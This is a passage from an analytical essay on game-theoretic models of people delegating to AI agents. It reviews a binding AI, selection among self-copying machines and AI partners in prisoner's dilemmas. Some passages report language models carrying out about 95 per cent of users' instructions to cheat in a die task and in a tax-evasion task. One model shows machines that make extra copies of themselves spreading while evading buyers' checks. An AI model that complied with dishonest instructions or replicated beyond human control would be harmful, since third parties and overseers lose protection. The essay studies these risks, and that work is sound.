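The right to refuse doesn't guarantee this outcome. The original equilibrium also survives, because a user of the binding AI still expects 6 × 1/6 = 1 from dealing with a user of the free AI, compared with 0.5 from refusing. In a third equilibrium, all conditional cooperators use the binding AI and refuse everyone else, while selfish people deal with one another. If a tenth of people are conditional cooperators, they earn 0.75 on average and selfish people earn 0.95, because conditional cooperators refuse nine partners in ten and get only 0.5 each time. Their share of the population can then decline even when it is already below one sixth. The model doesn't determine which equilibrium people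 would reach.

### Which assumptions the decline depends on

The erosion result requires people to meet at random. Suppose instead that 30 per cent of people are conditional cooperators, and that people are matched with their own type in two in five meetings and at random in the rest. A conditional cooperator then meets another conditional cooperator 58 per cent of the time, while a selfish person meets one only 18 per cent of the time. If conditional cooperators choose between the AIs as before, they earn 1.78 on average and selfish people earn 1.62, so conscience spreads. With these numbers, conditional cooperators earn more than selfish people once more than about a third of meetings are matched by type. If people could choose their partners, users of the binding AI would have a reason to seek each other out.

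The result also requires the binding AI to cooperate with everyone. An AI that cooperated only with copies of itself, like the programs in program equilibrium, would earn 3 from another copy and 1 from a free AI used by a selfish person. Selfish people would want this AI too, because they would earn 3 from its other users instead of 1. Nobody would be exploited, and conscience would neither spread nor decline. I think this is the result's biggest limitation, because someone who can sell an AI that always cooperates can probably also sell one that checks its partner's AI first.

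The assumption that preferences spread by material payoff is doubtful for a new technology. If children inherit their preferences, the decline takes generations, and people will have replaced their AIs many times by then. Imitation is faster, but preferences in this model are hidden. An imitator can see who is doing well and which AI they use, but not how they feel about cheating, so he may copy their choice of AI and keep his conscience. If all conditional cooperators did that while they were a minority, cooperation would collapse, but their number would not fall, and they would soon have a reason to use the binding AI again. People also deal with friends and relatives without an AI, and a conscience may benefit them enough there to make up for the losses.

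Finally, the binding AI is useful only if conditional cooperators want to cooperate with a machine that is certain to cooperate. *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* compares 600 people in Japan with 604 in the United States who played a one-shot trust game or prisoner's dilemma with a human or an AI. The Japanese participants cooperated as much with AI agents as with humans, whereas the Americans cooperated less with AI agents. If cooperating with a machine gave someone an extra utility of only 1, she would value cooperating at 4 and cheating at 5, so she would cheat and nobody would gain by using the binding AI. People may be more considerate when the machine is acting for another person, as it is in this model.

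People may not respond best to partners that are certain to cooperate. *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly* reports an experiment with 1,152 participants in which language models played selfish, cooperative or fair characters and could talk to their partners first. Only the fair characters drew as much cooperation from people as people get from each other, although these characters sometimes broke their promises.

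### Machines that copy themselves

Selection could also act on the machines. Dan Hendrycks argued in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that competition may favour unconstrained AIs, because they can behave well when it is useful without giving up other profitable actions. Ao and Wu reach a similar conclusion for a different reason. Their binding AI is valuable because it is constrained, and it loses its users only as the population changes. *The Selfish Machine* disagrees with Hendrycks, arguing that people choose which AIs to keep and may well choose obedient ones, so even ruthless market competition need not favour selfish traits. It accepts that AIs could be a grave danger if they reproduced without human supervision.

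*Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (Ely and Szentes, 2024) models a market in which machines reproduce but people control their electricity. Each machine's software determines how many copies of itself the machine makes before it starts producing goods for people. The efficient machine makes one copy to replace itself and uses the rest of its output for goods. A slight error in the software could produce a machine that makes more copies.

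If buyers can read the software perfectly, they can refuse to pay for faulty machines. If they do, firms have no reason to supply those machines with electricity, and the machines don't spread. But transparency alone isn't enough. If buyers paid the same price for faulty machines as for sound ones, the faulty ones would spread even though everyone could recognise them.

If buyers can't read the software, the only stable outcome is one in which machines make only more machines and nothing for people to consume. The same is true if buyers get a very accurate but imperfect reading of how many copies a machine has made. Suppose the reading can be wrong by up to 0.1, and errors become steadily rarer as they approach that limit. A machine that makes 1 per cent more copies than it should gives a suspicious reading only once in 200 times. Even if buyers scrapped all its copies each time, its line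 would grow by a factor of 1.01 × 0.995, or about 1.005, per generation. A machine that made 5 per cent more would give a suspicious reading one time in eight, and its line would shrink. More accurate readings reduce the size of the deviations that can spread, but don't eliminate them.

This result depends on large errors being rare. If every error up to 0.1 were equally likely, the machine making 1 per cent more copies would give a suspicious reading one time in 20, and buyers who scrapped its copies would eliminate its line. Buyers in the model also judge each machine by a single reading. Someone with thousands of readings from the same line of machines would probably notice the extra 1 per cent.

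Better information therefore has opposite effects in the two models. In Ely and Szentes's market, it helps buyers stop supporting harmful machines. In Ao and Wu's model, it makes the constraint more useful. But people can see each other's AIs, not each other's preferences, so the user of a binding AI still can't tell which users of the free AI will exploit her.

### Machines as partners

Machines can also be people's partners in an interaction, rather than their delegates. *Discriminatory or Samaritan* (Booker, Miranda and colleagues, 2023) models people playing a one-shot prisoner's dilemma with a mixture of other people and AIs. A Samaritan AI cooperates with everyone. A Discriminatory AI cooperates with cooperators and defects against defectors, and in the main version it always tells the two apart. People tend to copy whoever earns more, and the strength of that tendency varies.

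With the payoffs used here, Discriminatory AIs can keep everyone cooperating if they make up more than half of the population, because a defector gets 1 from them and a cooperator gets 3. Samaritans make defection more profitable, since a defector gets 5 from each of them. They help sustain cooperation only because people sometimes copy them despite their low earnings. If people pay so little attention to earnings that 45 per cent of the time they copy someone who earns 2 less than they do, the equations imply that 18 per cent Samaritans are enough to keep everyone cooperating. If they copy such a person only 12 per cent of the time, it takes 86 per cent. Samaritans are therefore more effective than Discriminatory AIs only where people pay little attention to earnings.

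In the published version of this work, *Emergence of cooperation in the one-shot Prisoner's dilemma* (Zimmaro, Miranda and colleagues, 2024), people can sometimes tell humans from AIs. Cooperation is then higher if people ignore how well the AIs are doing, presumably because they are more willing to copy a Samaritan when they disregard its losses.

In these models the number of machines is fixed, so Samaritans keep cooperating no matter how much people exploit them. Ao and Wu's binding AI behaves like a Samaritan but needs a user willing to bear the losses. A government or company could pay for Samaritans as a public service, but the cooperation would then depend on the funder's budget.

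### What people ask machines to do

Ao and Wu assume that delegation doesn't change anyone's preferences, whether people tell an AI exactly what to do or describe what they want and let it decide. In *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) found that the way people give instructions matters a great deal. In the first study, 597 people played a game with ten private die rolls, reporting the rolls themselves or having a machine do it. Each roll paid the reported number in cents.

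| How participants reported | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| They reported the rolls themselves | 95% |
| They gave the machine a rule for each number | about 75% |
| They chose examples for the machine to learn from | about 50% |
| They set a dial between accuracy and profit | about 15% |

A second study, in which 801 people could choose whether to delegate, gave very similar results among those who delegated. Köbis and colleagues think that vague instructions let people profit from cheating without having to tell the machine to cheat. If the same happened in a prisoner's dilemma, a conditional cooperator who left the details to her AI might feel less attached to honest dealing. Once b fell below 2, she would behave like a selfish person. This could happen as soon as she started delegating, without any change in the population over generations.

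In a third study, 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language for human and machine agents, and asked both to cheat about equally often. Across this die task and a similar one about tax evasion, human agents carried out only about 25 to 40 per cent of the instructions to cheat fully, even though they lost money by refusing. The language models, which included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet and are now old, carried out about 95 per cent in the die task and 60 per cent in the tax task. A human agent's conscience can therefore protect third parties from the person he works for, and replacing him with a compliant machine removes that protection.

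Köbis and colleagues also tried adding warnings. A general reminder about fairness helped less than an explicit ban on misreporting die rolls, and the ban worked best when they added it to the end of the user's instructions. Even then, it didn't usually eliminate cheating. Such a ban would be a poor commitment device, because a partner can't see the user's instructions and the user could leave the ban out.

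In a supplementary study, participants chose an agent after seeing its past reports. They preferred dishonest agents, and were more willing to choose a completely dishonest machine than a completely dishonest human. But the die-roll task had no partner who could see which agent a participant had picked and cooperate in return, so an honest agent could only lose them money. The result is therefore weak evidence that people would reject the binding AI.
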